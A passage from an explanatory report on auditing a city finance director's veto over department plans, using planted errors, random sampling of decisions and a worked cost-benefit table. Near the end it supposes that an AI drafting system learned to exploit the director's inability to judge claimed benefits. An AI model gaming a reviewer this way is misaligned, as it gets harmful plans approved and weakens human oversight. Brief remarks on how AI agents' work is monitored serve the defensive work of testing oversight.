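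US airports had trouble running such tests. According to *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), nearly 14% of airports reported no results from planted images in 2013. At some airports, the function had been off for long periods because it didn't work with new machines. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which employs the screeners, also tested them by sending people through checkpoints with prohibited items. In 2015 it had a contractor repeat these tests at 40 airports, and screeners did worse than when local staff ran them. TSA officials suspected that the local tests hadn't stayed secret, because it was hard to find testers the screeners wouldn't recognise.

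A commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations concludes that such tests should be independent and unannounced. So the city's departments shouldn't plant the errors in their own plans, and the finance director shouldn't know which plans contain them. In 2019, GAO also recommended choosing the test scenarios according to risk. Someone must also withdraw each plan with a planted error after the director's verdict, so that the city doesn't carry it out.

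Errors in documents are harder to design than images of guns. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The systems found nearly all the errors in the first set, so Litvak had to write subtler ones. The best system then caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. For the seven that they all missed, Litvak had deleted something, such as a statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took. A test of the director should therefore include plans that omit an important drawback.

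*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses a design that measures false alarms, which Litvak didn't measure. Reviewers get one clean copy of each paper and three copies with errors, which range from subtle to blatant. Each faulty copy contains only four errors, because a paper full of mistakes would be unrealistic. The city could use clean copies to check whether the director catches more errors only because she has started to object to everything.

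Testers should also introduce the errors at the start of the process. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI agents' work each week, and that people review about 50 of them. Giving errors directly to those reviewers would test their judgement, but not how likely an error is to reach them. The automated check needs testing too. In *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, the developer recreated failures to see whether each check would report them.

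Suppose the director catches 80 of 100 planted errors. The 95% interval for her detection rate is about 71% to 87%. If she also passes 95% of clean plans, her approval multiplies the odds that a plan is good by about 4.8 (range 3.3 to 7.1). These figures apply only to errors like the planted ones, mixed in the same proportions. If 20 of the 100 were exaggerated benefits and she caught 6 of those, the interval for that kind of error is 15% to 52%.

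A test of this size would more than double the work of a director who reads 100 plans a year. A small city might have to spread the test over several years or pool results with other cities.

### Following up decisions

The city has to check a random sample of the plans the director accepted, because planted errors can't show what the departments get past her. If it investigates only complaints, it will miss the failures that nobody notices. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a similar check for AI companies, which would take random samples of AI-generated work and record what kind of human review it had, which defects turned up, how serious they were and how long they took to find.

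The city should also sample vetoed plans, although nobody can observe the outcome of a plan that was never carried out. It could pay for a full independent review of each sampled plan, or carry out a few small ones at random, much as some decision markets would reject a few proposals at random.

Repeating these checks every year shows whether approval is becoming a worse guide to correctness. If the director accepts more plans but the plans are no better, the departments have probably learned her blind spots, or she has become less careful. Planted errors can help distinguish between these two explanations.

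If she records a verdict before seeing the recommendation, the city can also count how often she gives up a correct verdict for wrong advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that this works only when the first verdict and the advice differ. When they agree, nobody can tell whether she relied on the advice.

None of this shows how expecting a veto changes the plans. To find out, the city could exempt some small, reversible plans from review at random. It would tell half of the departments with exempt plans about the exemption before they start drafting, and the other half after they submit. Any difference in quality between the two groups' plans would come from the expectation of a veto. A small city would need several years of trials to detect a modest difference.

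### Should the city keep its veto?

Suppose the city has collected the following evidence over the past year (own example):

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Plans the director accepted | 94 of 100 |
| Planted costing mistakes she caught | 58 of 60 |
| Planted omissions of a cost she caught | 16 of 20 |
| Planted exaggerations of benefits she caught | 6 of 20 |
| Clean copies she passed | 38 of 40 |
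| Accepted plans that turned out to be bad | 8 of 40 sampled, 7 of them because of exaggerated benefits |
| Vetoed plans that turned out to be bad | 4 of 6 |

The sample suggests that she accepted about 75 good plans and 19 bad ones. Counting the plans she vetoed, the departments submitted about 77 good plans and 23 bad ones. Some years earlier, in the opening example, they submitted 80 good plans, and she accepted 78 plans, only 2 of them bad. The plans have hardly changed in quality, but she now accepts far more of the bad ones.

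She caught 80 of the 100 planted errors, so she is still reading. If the departments' bad plans were like the planted ones, she would have passed about 5 of the 23 instead of 19. The most likely explanation is that the departments, or the AI system they use, have learned that she can't judge claims about benefits.

To compare the options, let a bad plan do twice as much harm as a good plan does good, and let each review cost 5% of a good plan's benefit. An independent engineer could estimate each plan's benefits for another 10%. Assume that this would stop 12 of the 19 bad plans and 3 good ones. The table measures everything in units of one good plan's benefit:

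| Option | Good plans accepted | Bad plans accepted | Cost of review | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the veto as it is | 75 | 19 | 5 | 32 |
| Remove it, and the same plans arrive | 77 | 23 | 0 | 31 |
| Remove it, and 10 more bad plans arrive | 77 | 33 | 0 | 11 |
| Keep it and add independent estimates | 72 | 7 | 15 | 43 |

The director's rejections alone barely justify the time she spends reviewing plans. But she is good at finding costing mistakes, and the departments may be holding back plans that contain them. The city hasn't run the exemption trial, so it doesn't know how many of those plans the departments would submit if it removed her veto. It should keep the veto, because removing it would lose a lot if there were many such plans and gain nothing even if there were few.

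It should also make the estimates worthwhile. The sample had only 40 accepted plans, so the true number of bad ones among the 94 could be from about 10 to 33. If the engineer stops the same proportion of them, the estimates roughly break even at the low end and gain about 29 at the high end.

The other designs don't fit this city's problem as well. A menu would help if she often vetoed plans for being too large, and an evidence requirement would help if she vetoed many good ones, but she vetoed only 2. Rotating the reviewers would achieve little unless some of them could judge benefits. Recording her verdict before she sees the recommendation is easy enough to try anyway. The city should also stop using approval rates to choose its drafting system.

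The city should therefore change the veto and check the accepted plans again after a year. If the estimates work as assumed, about 9% of accepted plans will be bad instead of 20%. A sample of 40 might not show the difference, so the city should check every plan accepted that year. If the share is still close to 20%, the departments have probably learned to get past the engineer as well. The city should then stop paying for the estimates and, for plans it can reverse, replace the veto with later audits. For the rest, it should have specialists check every figure before it commits any money.
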